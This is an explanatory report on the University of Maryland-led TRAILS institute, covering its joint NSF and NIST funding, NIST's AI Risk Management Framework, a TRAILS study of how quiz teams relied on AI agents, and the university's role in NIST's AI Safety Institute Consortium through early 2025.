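# TRAILS and NIST: joint funding, AI standards work and the AI Safety Institute Consortium

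## TRAILS, NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) studies what makes people trust artificial intelligence and how to build and govern AI systems that deserve that trust. The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University as partners. Two US federal agencies jointly fund it: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and technical standards. NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. The framework came out in January 2023, and TRAILS opened on 4 May that year.

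### The institute and its research

Hal Daumé III, a professor of computer science at Maryland, directs TRAILS. In the University of Maryland's launch announcement, *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), he described two ways trust goes wrong. People "overtrust" a system when they rely on it for things it cannot do, and they may hand over power to a system that does not act in their interest. They "undertrust" it when they avoid a system that would have helped them. On this view, trust should match how trustworthy the system is. TRAILS's published strategy is slightly at odds with this, since it describes research that will increase trust in AI over time, and the two aims agree only if the systems also improve.

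TRAILS's *Research* describes four lines of work. Katie Shilton of Maryland leads the work on participation, which involves the people a system affects, and their values, in its design. Tom Goldstein, also of Maryland, leads the technical work on algorithms, methods and metrics that reflect those values. David Broniatowski of George Washington, the deputy director of TRAILS, studies how people make sense of AI systems and whether a system's reliability, fairness and transparency lead them to trust it appropriately. Susan Ariel Aaronson, also of George Washington, works on governance, studying how policymakers can foster trust in AI and give more people a say in it. Virginia Byrne's group at Morgan State runs community projects on AI and education that relate to all four lines. Cornell, which the launch announcement listed as a source of additional support, is now a full partner and contributes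 research on human judgment and risk.

The individual projects are more varied than these headings suggest. Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI* lists seven small grants from one round. One team is building open-source software that lets people test a language model for their own context. Another is running experiments on how potential jurors judge similarity in copyright cases about AI, and an engineer is comparing how older safety fields divide responsibility among different actors. In August, Ventsias (2026) reported on a later round that includes a project on measuring how people express trust in AI. So only part of TRAILS's work is measurement in the sense that matters to NIST.

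When TRAILS launched, the University of Maryland expected NIST officials to collaborate with the institute on measures, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can score a system), test beds (controlled settings for trying systems out) and methods of certification. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, gave the reason in the agency's announcement, saying that the ability to measure a system's trustworthiness, and its effects on people and society, "is limited" (NIST, 2023).

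### Guidelines, standards and regulations

NIST, which Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, is now part of the Department of Commerce. It is a non-regulatory agency, so it does not license AI products or fine the companies that make them, and its influence comes from others choosing to use its work.

The work usually starts with research. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Elham Tabassi's October 2023 testimony to Congress, describes how NIST does this for AI. Researchers first settle terms and definitions, since two laboratories cannot compare results on "fairness" if they mean different things by it. They then develop metrics and test data, and evaluate the systems. NIST has done this for automated fingerprint identification since the 1960s, and later began doing it for face recognition and text search. Such evaluations help researchers agree on methods, and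 they support the writing of standards.

NIST can put what it has learned into a guideline, which is voluntary advice published under its own name. NIST's *Documentary Standards* defines a documentary standard as a document that gives an agreed way to carry out a technical process. In the United States, private non-profit bodies write most of these standards, by consensus among experts from industry, government and universities. For example, IEEE, an engineers' association, wrote the standards behind Wi-Fi. NIST sends staff to these bodies' committees and contributes research. Sometimes a NIST guideline leads to a standard, as when its Cybersecurity Framework became the basis of an international one. NIST also issues a few standards of its own, notably for federal government computer systems.

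A regulation is a binding rule made under legal authority, unlike a guideline or a voluntary standard. For example, after the Champlain Towers South building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, NIST took on the job of investigating why it fell and recommending how to make similar buildings safer. The International Code Council, a separate organisation, may turn recommendations like these into a building code. Builders have to follow the code only where a legislature or another public authority makes it law. A NIST measurement can therefore become part of a legal requirement, but only through the decisions of other bodies.

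For AI, NIST is trying a quicker route to a standard. In March 2025 it announced "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it writes with public input and then submits to a private standards body as proposals. The first, on public documentation for AI systems, was open for comment until 16 September 2026, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates US voluntary standards. NIST has also released an outline for a zero draft on testing and evaluation. It wants topics that already have a body of science behind them, so the research is still needed.

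### What the AI RMF contains

Congress told NIST to write the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) applies to any sector and any kind of AI system. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, within the law that already applies to it. NIST is now revising the framework.

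Seven characteristics make up NIST's account of a trustworthy system:

- **Valid and reliable.** Evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing without failure for a given time under given conditions. NIST treats this as the base for the other six.
- **Safe.** Under defined conditions the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
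- **Secure and resilient.** It resists unauthorised access and can withstand or recover from unexpected events.
- **Accountable and transparent.** People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which they often need in order to seek redress.
- **Explainable and interpretable.** Explainability concerns the mechanism that produces an output; interpretability concerns what the output means, given the system's purpose.
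- **Privacy-enhanced.** The system protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over information about themselves.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed.** Bias here includes the habits of institutions and users as well as flaws in data.

The seven characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. NIST leaves the balance and the thresholds to human judgment in each case. All seven describe the system rather than whether its users trust it. NIST briefly addresses users in an appendix on human-AI interaction, mostly by listing topics that need more research, including how far people feel able to challenge a system's output.

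The practical half of the document, which the agency also publishes separately as NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, training and division of responsibilities. Map covers the system's purpose, its users and the people it might harm. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers choosing how to respond to the risks and carrying out the response. The functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short statement of an outcome. Under Measure 2.11, for example, the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and go on to Map, but it does not intend the Core as a checklist or a fixed order of steps.

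The framework's short statements give little help to people who have to carry them out, so NIST also publishes a voluntary companion Playbook of suggested actions. Profiles adapt the framework to a particular setting, such as hiring, or to a technology used in many sectors. An organisation can also write one profile of how it manages AI now and another of how it wants to manage it, then work to close the gap between them.

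NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) is the profile most relevant to chatbots. It covers systems that produce text, images and other content, and pairs twelve risks with suggested actions. The risks range from help with chemical and biological weapons to breaches of copyright. One is confabulation, the confident presentation of false content. NIST attributes it to the way language models predict likely words, which can be untrue. Another, "human-AI configuration", includes over-reliance on a system and aversion to it, which are close to Daumé's overtrust and undertrust. NIST also acknowledges in the profile that the science of measuring AI is generally immature.

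### A chatbot for a wildfire

Erica Gralla and Rebecca Hwa of George Washington University received one of the TRAILS seed grants in the Maryland Today list to study how to measure and improve the trustworthiness of language models in disaster recovery, using data on evacuation decisions in the Los Angeles wildfires. A county emergency office would face this problem if, for example, it wanted a chatbot built on a company's language model to tell residents during a wildfire whether their street is under an evacuation order, which roads are open and where the shelter is.

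Under Govern, the office names the official responsible for the chatbot, decides how much risk it will tolerate and plans for what to do if the company's model fails. Under Map, it describes the users (frightened, in a hurry, perhaps not fluent in English) and the likely harms, the worst of which is a wrong answer that sends someone towards the fire. It also lists the benefits, such as answering thousands of people when the phone lines are full. NIST expects the office to know enough by this point to make a first decision on whether to go ahead, and in this example it decides to do so.

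Under the Measure function, the office tests the chatbot on questions with known answers and finds that it gets 95% of them right. But accuracy alone, as Tabassi told Congress, is not enough to decide whether deploying a system is warranted. The same accuracy can pose very different dangers depending on how often people act on the answers. If 1,000 residents ask one question each, 950 get a correct answer and 50 a wrong one. If nine in ten act on whatever they read, 45 people follow wrong advice and 95 ignore good advice. If only half act on it, 25 follow wrong advice and 475 ignore good advice.

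To tell these cases apart, the office also needs to know how often residents act on the chatbot's correct answers and how often they act on its wrong ones. Ideally the first rate would be high and the second low. A survey that asks residents whether they trust the chatbot measures neither. An experiment with volunteers might measure both, but volunteers at a desk may not act like residents who can smell smoke, and NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. It is also hard to choose a baseline for these rates, since residents sometimes follow a human dispatcher's mistakes too, and the office may have no record of how often.

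The process stalls at Measure, where one outcome is that the organisation has shown the system to be safe, with a remaining risk no greater than it will tolerate. The office cannot show this because it knows how often the chatbot errs but not how often an error leads somebody to act. Under the framework, the office should document any risk it cannot measure and consider other ways of tracking it. The remaining steps will not produce the missing figures, so the office must decide under Manage whether to proceed with deployment without them.

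A cautious office would stop there or limit the chatbot to repeating official orders word for word, but a less cautious one could note the gap, accept the risk and launch without breaking any NIST rule. NIST advises halting a system whose risk is unacceptable. It also writes that being unable to measure a risk does not make the risk high or low, so a missing measure does not by itself call for a halt.

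NIST names this kind of gap in its roadmap for the framework. The roadmap's priorities include better tools for evaluating trustworthiness and guidance on how people and AI systems should work together, and NIST expects outside organisations to do some of the work. TRAILS is an obvious candidate because it studies how people make sense of AI. It is connected to NIST in three ways: NIST puts money into the institute, the institute's research could feed into NIST's guidelines and standards, and the University of Maryland belongs to the consortium of outside organisations that NIST set up for its AI safety work. One of these ties does not imply the others, since an agency can fund research it never uses and a university can join a consortium without a grant.

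## The joint award and the research NIST wanted, 2021 to 2024

TRAILS won its funding in a competition that NSF opened on 8 October 2021. The call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), offered about $140 million for seven institutes, at $16 million to $20 million each over four or five years. Applicants chose among six themes, some of which other agencies helped fund. The Department of Agriculture paid the full cost of the theme on farming and forestry, while NIST gave "partial support" to Theme 5, "Trustworthy AI". In its description of Theme 5, NSF explained what NIST hoped to get from the institute.

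### What NSF required and what it only encouraged

Every Theme 5 proposal had to cover three dimensions. Under "Foundations of Trust and Trustworthiness", researchers would use theory and experiment to work out what makes an AI system trustworthy and what makes people trust it. NSF compared AI with cars and electric lighting, which people trust because they are reliable, meet measurable standards and fail in familiar ways. Under "Building Trustworthy Systems", researchers would make systems that can estimate how well they can perform in a given situation, recover from problems and warn users of their limits in time. NSF also included factors outside the software, such as who was on the development team and whether the people affected had a say. "Ethical and Societal Considerations" covered the values of the people affected and the institutions they live and work in, an area NSF thought relatively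 underdeveloped.

The institute also had to combine the three dimensions into one programme and choose at least one area of use where AI significantly affects people. NSF added that in all three dimensions "sound measurement processes and science need to be established", a condition close to NIST's own work.

NSF was less firm about the institute's work with NIST. It wrote that the institute "should play a major role" in developing measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods. The institute "will collaborate closely with NIST as a research partner", but the areas of collaboration "may include" benchmarks, metrics and best practices for building, buying, deploying and evaluating AI. NIST "welcomes" help choosing grand challenge problems (hard problems that a whole field agrees to work on) and building data sets for them. NSF also encouraged "creative plans" for engaging with NIST.

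The winner had to work with NIST in some way, but the call did not require it to produce a benchmark. NSF listed no product that the institute had to deliver to NIST and set no delivery date, and Theme 5 does not mention the AI RMF. The cooperative agreement that followed may contain additional terms.

The competition's general rules gave NIST a few firmer commitments. NSF promised to consider the views of all funding partners before choosing the winners, though it kept the final decision, and to pass the institutes' annual reports to partner agencies. Winners had to publish their results, data and software promptly, and to give the federal government a free licence to inventions and written works from the research. NIST can therefore read and reuse what TRAILS produces, but these rules don't require it to.

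### The award

NSF made the award to the University of Maryland as cooperative agreement 2229885, which runs from 1 June 2023 to 31 May 2028. Under a cooperative agreement, the funding agency, here NSF, stays involved in the work. The University of Maryland's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* gives the planned total as $20 million.

The government commits such money in instalments, called obligations. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a page on a commercial site that republishes federal award records, shows obligations rising from an initial $2.25 million to $17,190,049. The record was last modified on 10 September 2025, a little under halfway through the five years. By then the government had committed 86% of the planned total, leaving about $2.8 million to commit. An obligation is a promise to pay, so these figures do not show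 how much TRAILS had spent. The university's page gives an older running total of $7,626,273.

NIST's share is harder to establish. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), a supplement to the president's budget, lists yearly amounts for institutes that the Department of Agriculture funds. Its TRAILS entry names NSF and NIST as funders but gives no amount for either. HigherGov traces $7,626,273 of the award to an NSF research account, but NIST may still have contributed, because one agency can transfer its contribution to another before the award goes out. The $20 million is a joint figure and does not show how much NIST spent on TRAILS.

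Early announcements also differed on who funded TRAILS. In May 2023 the University of Maryland described it as "funded by a $20 million award from NSF", although it also expected NIST to collaborate. NSF credited both agencies when it announced the seven institutes. University of Maryland (2024) later attributed the $20 million to both NSF and NIST, as did TRAILS in August 2026.

In the public summary of the award, which HigherGov reproduces, TRAILS offered new measures of how well people can interpret and explain AI systems, drawing on psychometrics (the methods behind psychological tests) and on experiments. It also offered best practices for industry and government. Its chosen areas of use were systems that spread information, such as social media, and energy-intensive ones, such as autonomous systems. The summary does not mention test beds or certification, and it mentions NIST only as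 a funder. TRAILS had taken up the part of the research NIST wanted that concerns people's perceptions, and was less explicit about the rest.

### The call and the AI RMF compared

In Theme 5, NSF named eight qualities that researchers had already begun to study as parts of trustworthiness. These qualities match most of the seven characteristics NIST later put in the AI RMF.

| Named in the 2021 call | Closest characteristic in the AI RMF |
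|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | Safe |
| None | Secure and resilient |
| Accountability, transparency | Accountable and transparent |
| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |

Elsewhere in the theme, NSF asked for systems that withstand unexpected events, cope with data "designed to fool the system" and repair themselves. That covers much of what NIST means by "secure and resilient", so the gap in the third row is smaller than it looks.

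TRAILS can't have grown out of the AI RMF, because NSF published the call 15 months before NIST published the framework, and full proposals were due on 13 May 2022, eight months before the framework came out. The lists probably match because both agencies drew on the same research. The match also doesn't show that TRAILS applied the framework afterwards, since a project on fairness or privacy would fit either list even if its researchers had never read the AI RMF.

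The call and the framework differ more over users. NSF wanted systems that are also "trusted by the people who use and are affected by them", but users' trust is not among the seven characteristics in NIST's framework. When NIST's director, Locascio, welcomed TRAILS in 2023, NIST quoted her using NSF's exact words, so she had endorsed the study of trust itself.

### Measuring reliance in a quiz

One TRAILS-funded study comes close to making the measurement the wildfire office needed. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded when people relied on AI and whether they were right to. They ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, each team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16, knowing the agents only by nickname. The agents' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

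In one phase of the game an agent could answer on its own unless the team had muted it, so the players had to decide whether to trust it before seeing its answer. In the other phase the team first agreed on an answer without help, then saw each agent's answer, with a confidence score and an explanation, before choosing a final one. The researchers recorded the team's first answer, so they could see what the AI changed. The 24 matches produced 387 decisions about muting and 1,440 about whether to adopt an agent's answer.

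The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking an agent at random would have scored 59.4%. Picking a correct agent whenever there was one would have scored 77.6%, so the teams got some questions right that no agent did. When a team started with the right answer, it switched to an agent's wrong one 1.7% of the time, which Gor and colleagues call over-reliance. When a team started with a wrong answer and an agent offered the right one, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time, which they call under-reliance.

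The 1.7% covers only teams that already knew the answer, so it is less reassuring than it looks. In 50.7% of cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in one. These teams adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. Teams with little to go on therefore accepted a wrong answer in roughly 13% of all decisions (0.507 × 0.963 × 0.266). Under the study's definition, this isn't over-reliance if the team had no correct answer to give up. Accepting an agent's answer was also sensible in the quiz, since a wrong answer in this phase scored no worse than a blank. But a resident who asks a chatbot whether their street is under an evacuation order usually doesn't know either, and for them a wrong answer may be much worse than none.

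Some results also differed sharply from the averages. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team's rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Decisions that players based on confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Agreement between the two agents looked like a much better guide, and Gor and colleagues report that teams who followed it were right every time. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that when both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time.

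The researchers also tested 57 features of the agents' explanations to see which predicted that an answer was correct and which predicted that players would choose it. A language model rated how well each explanation showed understanding of the question, and this rating predicted correctness 76% of the time. The players' choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Only the use of evidence from the question ranked high as a predictor of both. This is relevant to the AI RMF's "explainable and interpretable" characteristic, because an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge the answer.

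Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on, but only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment and 73% came too late.

The study's method should apply to other settings better than its numbers do. The players were quiz enthusiasts, and the question writers tried to exploit known weaknesses of AI. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than newer ones. The study was observational, so it cannot show that a confidence score or an explanation caused a decision. A wildfire office could still copy the design by asking volunteers what they would do before and after they see the chatbot's answer. Gor and colleagues released their data and software, much as NSF had hoped in 2021. No NIST employee is among the authors, and their acknowledgements list NSF and the award number but not NIST.

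### Work shared with NIST

After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, NIST asked for outside advice. The University of Maryland reported that TRAILS faculty replied with comments on participation in design, values, and collaboration between people and AI. This is weak evidence of a special relationship, since anyone can answer a request for information, and the university did not report what NIST did with the replies.

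Joint papers are better evidence. *Improving the TENOR of Labeling* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies topic models, which are programs that sort large collections of documents by theme. Three of its eight authors, Emily Walpole, Alden Dima and Juan Fung, worked at NIST, and the others worked at Maryland and Morgan State. The same eight people wrote a NIST Technical Note, *Human-in-the-loop Technical Document Annotation* (Fung, Li and colleagues), on software that helps people label technical documents. The University of Maryland's list of TRAILS papers from one of its research groups includes neither work, so the award may not have contributed to either.

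That list does include a follow-up that Dima and Fung co-wrote. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) tested whether such tools help people learn what is in a collection. They gave each of 120 users one of four tools and one of two collections, either summaries of bills in Congress or invented science-fiction plots. LDA, an older statistical method, describes each theme with a list of keywords. TopicGPT and LLooM use a language model to write the descriptions. In BASS, the researchers' own tool, a language model suggests themes and the user accepts or changes them.

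Users answered the same questions before and after working with their tool. Annotators then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to rank the tools with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tool a strength *p* such that tool *i* beats tool *j* with probability *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

On the bills, LLooM scored lowest on purity, a standard measure of sorting, with 0.23 compared with 0.70 for LDA. Yet annotators preferred the answers of people who had used LLooM to those of LDA users. The purity score did not predict how much the system helped its users, and relying on the wildfire chatbot's 95% has the same problem. BASS users gave the best answers on both collections. They accepted 93% of its suggestions on the bills and 62% on the fiction. Li and colleagues conclude that supervision adds little when documents are easy to sort, but the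 93% could also mean that users had stopped checking the suggestions.

The 2025 study is the clearest link between TRAILS money and NIST staff, but the link is between researchers. Fung worked in the Applied Economics Office of NIST's Engineering Laboratory, and sorting documents is quite different from writing guidance on AI risk. NIST would have adopted TRAILS research if it had used a TRAILS result in a guideline or recommended a TRAILS measure to others. The university's list of papers and its account of the replies to NIST include no such case, so adoption is unproven but not ruled out.

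One project shows influence in the other direction. The University of Maryland's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* describes a toolkit that Ryan Watkins, David Lippert and Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University planned for students and staff who build their own chatbots, such as one for a history course. They intended to base it on established protocols for trustworthy AI, including NIST's.

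## The University of Maryland joins the AI Safety Institute Consortium, 2023 to 2024

Five months into the TRAILS award, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST a list of new AI safety tasks. In November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute, to be based at NIST. On 2 November, NIST invited outside organisations to form a consortium that would work with the institute. The University of Maryland joined in February 2024, with TRAILS as one of two co-leaders of the university's part.

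### The institute, the consortium and the award

The AI Safety Institute was a government office. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, set out her plans in June 2024, in slides that NIST published in the same file as Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). Her staff would test "frontier models", the most capable AI systems, and tell the developers what they found. The tests would start with abilities that could threaten national security. The staff would also do research and write guidance.

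The consortium was a group of outside organisations. NIST's first list of members includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also the New York Public Library, the State of Kansas's technology office and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. There were more than 200 members at the launch in February 2024 and more than 280 by June. (In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium.)

The institute tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both consortium members, but membership gave the others no part in the testing and gave a university no right to see an unreleased model. In August 2024 the institute signed a separate memorandum of understanding with each company that gave it access to new models before and after their public launch, according to ExecutiveGov's *US AI Safety Institute Inks Research & Testing Agreements With OpenAI, Anthropic*. That October, Locascio (2024), in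 *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*, listed the evaluations among the institute's own activities and the consortium among public-private partnerships. She also reported that a new national security memorandum required the institute to test at least two frontier models before release.

Locascio's slides also show that the AI RMF belonged to another part of NIST, the AI Innovation Lab. The consortium worked with both the lab and the institute. The lab seems the more natural partner for TRAILS, which mostly studies how people use and govern AI, because the institute initially focused on national security threats.

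| | What it was | Start | The University of Maryland's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS award | Federal money for university research | June 2023 | Holds the award and leads the research |
| AI Safety Institute | NIST office that tested models and wrote guidance | November 2023 | Worked with it through the consortium |
| Consortium | Outside organisations working with NIST | February 2024 | Member from the launch |

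### TRAILS and ARLIS as joint leaders

On 8 February 2024, the University of Maryland announced in *UMD Joins National Consortium Dedicated to Improving AI Trustworthiness and Safety* that two of its research centres, TRAILS and the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), would lead its work for the consortium. ARLIS works for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

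The university itself was the consortium member. NIST's list includes "University of Maryland, College Park" but does not mention TRAILS or ARLIS, although it does include another NSF AI institute, a weather and climate institute at the University of Oklahoma. Cornell joined separately. George Washington and Morgan State are not on the first list, so only two of the four TRAILS universities were members at the launch. George Washington may have joined later, because one of its professors, Zoe Szajnfarber, said in January 2025 that "many of us" were part of the consortium.

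ARLIS offered experience in AI engineering and in AI assurance, which means producing evidence that a system will do what its users need. Craig Lawrence, then its interim executive director, hoped the laboratory could help coordinate policy and methods across the federal government, according to ARLIS. The University of Maryland expected TRAILS to play a "significant role", citing its ongoing research and the proximity of two of its universities to federal agencies and laboratories. The university also mentioned a new $1.5 million programme of seed grants for eight projects meant to involve a wider range of people in developing and governing AI.

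Daumé connected the institute's work on trust to the consortium's focus on safety by saying that safety and trustworthiness are "inextricably interwoven", above all for communities that have had no voice in how AI systems are made. He did not spell out the argument, but the wildfire chatbot illustrates one possible argument. If its developers never consult residents who speak little English, the chatbot could give those residents muddled directions that endanger their lives, and a test that used only questions in fluent English would miss the problem.

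Kelly connected the two ideas differently, arguing in her slides that safety leads to trust, that trust gives people the confidence to adopt AI, and that adoption speeds up innovation. This hopeful account leaves out overtrust, which is half of the problem TRAILS was set up to study. The two views are compatible as long as somebody checks whether trust does follow safety, and TRAILS could offer that kind of research.

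### What members agreed to

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the notice that founded the group, opened membership to any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Applicants sent a letter describing their intended role and contributions, and NIST chose among the complete letters on a first come, first served basis. It had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The university's membership therefore shows that it had something relevant to offer and applied in time, but not that NIST ranked TRAILS above other research groups.

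Each member then signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. NIST could make other arrangements for organizations legally barred from signing one. NIST's original template set a fee of $1,000 a year. Members also had to contribute to the research, and the founding notice lists 17 fields of expertise that NIST wanted. Several suit TRAILS well, including fairness, explainability, human-AI interaction and psychometrics, the last of which TRAILS had already promised to use under its award. Members could instead provide data, models, or rooms for workshops and conferences. NIST did not guarantee that it would use anything a member proposed.

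The University of Maryland wrote that the agreement allowed the "seamless transfer of funding" between itself and the federal government, along with staff, services, equipment, intellectual property and other resources. But the law on CRADAs, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, allows funding to go only from the outside partner to the federal laboratory. The laboratory may provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and other resources, "but not funds to non-Federal parties". The university's list closely follows the wording of the statute, so somebody probably condensed the statute and left out the exception.

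So the $1,000 went from the member to NIST, and the CRADA could not bring any NIST money to TRAILS. The same law says that a CRADA, despite its similar name, is not a "cooperative agreement", the type of award that funds TRAILS. The law does not limit an agency's other powers, so NIST could still fund the university, but only through a separate award.

The statute also sets the basic rules on inventions. If a Maryland employee is the sole inventor of something a working group produces, the university can keep ownership and normally gives the government a free licence to use it. If a NIST employee invented it or helped to, NIST can license its rights to the university and must offer the university the option of an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. The government still keeps the right to use the invention without paying.

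NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but the statute bars the agency from disclosing a partner's trade secrets and lets it protect commercially sensitive results of the joint research for up to five years. Without some protection, companies would have little reason to show their data to competitors in the same working group. TRAILS researchers were used to NSF's stricter openness rules, but a study done with a company through the consortium could legally stay partly confidential for years.

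### The working groups

In the founding notice, NIST gave the consortium nine tasks, most of them about guidelines, benchmarks, test environments and detecting AI-generated content. The eighth was to explore how society and technology interact, including "the science of how humans make sense of and engage with AI", which is close to Broniatowski's part of TRAILS.

By June 2024 the consortium had five working groups, which Tabassi listed:

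- **Risk management for generative AI**, the subject of NIST's Generative AI Profile.
- **Synthetic content**, meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI.
- **Capability evaluations**, which test what a model can do, including what it could do in the wrong hands.
- **Red-teaming**, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
- **Safety and security** of the models themselves.

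These groups closely follow the executive order's priorities, and none had the eighth task as its main subject. The first group came closest because the Generative AI Profile includes over-reliance on AI among its risks. Anyone from TRAILS who wanted the consortium to measure when people rely on AI would have had to bring the idea to a group set up for a broader purpose. They might also have pursued it through red-teaming, since testers could look for answers that mislead users as well as answers that break a company's rules.

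It is hard to tell whether anyone tried. In their accounts of the consortium, NIST, ARLIS, the University of Maryland and George Washington University do not name a TRAILS researcher in any working group or credit TRAILS with a draft, data set or test. TRAILS reports having provided "expertise and strategic guidance" through partnerships with NIST, which is too general to tie to a particular group. Its researchers may well have joined calls and commented on drafts, which committees seldom publicise. But there is no recorded technical contribution comparable to the 2025 paper that Maryland researchers wrote with two NIST employees, which was unrelated to the consortium's five subjects.

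### The December 2024 plenary

TRAILS's best-documented contribution to the consortium was hosting a meeting. Members had met only online until December 2024, when they gathered at the University of Maryland to review the year's work and plan the next year's. GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2025) names TRAILS as the host, while TRAILS describes itself and NIST as co-hosts.

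The consortium probably held its first plenary meeting on Tuesday 3 December 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* gives 7 December, but that was a Saturday, an odd day for government staff and company representatives to meet. Werner (2024), *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute*, gives 3 December and adds that members could also attend online. BABL AI, an auditing company that sent a consultant to the meeting, posted that notice on 9 December. NIST posted its own account on 12 December and referred to "this week's event", which fits neither date.

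The consortium had grown to more than 290 members by then and was closed to new ones until some time in 2025. Members presented work on three topics. The first was a voluntary reporting template, a common form for sharing how organisations had managed the risks in the Generative AI Profile. This was the result closest to the AI RMF. An organisation like the wildfire office could use the template to share a method for measuring how often residents act on wrong answers, or to report that it had not found one.

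The second topic was how to test whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Members divided the problem into what a model can do, who might exploit it and how, and how to design the tests. These questions need separate answers because a model might give correct advice on a dangerous procedure but add little to the threat if the people likely to misuse it could not carry out the procedure or already knew how. The third topic was safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies run as an online service.

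All of this work was at an early stage. NIST described the chemical and biological work as "identifying paths" for the science, and the work on safeguards as an assessment of challenges and next steps. The reporting template was the most concrete of the three, but members presented only findings about how such reporting could work. Ten months after the launch was too soon to expect finished standards, since even the AI RMF took longer than that.

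NIST did not name the presenters, and its account mentions the University of Maryland only as the place where members met. Hosting was one of the contributions NIST had requested in the founding notice, and it gave TRAILS researchers a chance to meet people from the agency and from AI companies. It does not show that the university wrote or shaped any of the work presented. Evidence of technical influence would include, for example, a TRAILS author on the reporting template, or a TRAILS measure of reliance among the items organisations are meant to report.

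George Washington University's Trustworthy AI initiative, which is separate from TRAILS, held a reception the evening before. Szajnfarber, the initiative's faculty director and one of the researchers behind the planned chatbot toolkit, oversaw the event. Students presented their research to consortium members. One project examined how a companion robot could join the team caring for a child with autism, and another tested AI mentors for university courses. Both concern ordinary users in a particular setting, a subject the five working groups had largely left out.

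## Changes at NIST and what they meant for TRAILS, 2025 and 2026

Seven weeks after consortium members met in Maryland, President Trump returned to office, and he soon rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. The AI Safety Institute outlasted the order, but the administration renamed it twice over the next two years. The administration also asked NIST to revise the AI RMF and gave the consortium a new purpose and contract, while the TRAILS award continued.

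### Staff cuts and a reworded agreement

On 19 February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted people still on probation, normally their first year in a federal job. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were that new, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). The institute's director, Kelly, had already announced she was leaving, and Locascio had left NIST to run ANSI.

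Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the savings would be trivial and that the country would lose its ability to spot when AI is likely to create nuclear or biological risks. The Commerce Department did not answer Meyer's questions. The dismissals fitted a wider drive to shrink the government but conflicted with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, who had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted the world to follow American standards. Meyer wrote before any dismissals, so the article does not show how many people NIST lost. The consortium was more exposed to cuts at NIST than the TRAILS award was, because NIST ran the consortium while NSF managed the award.

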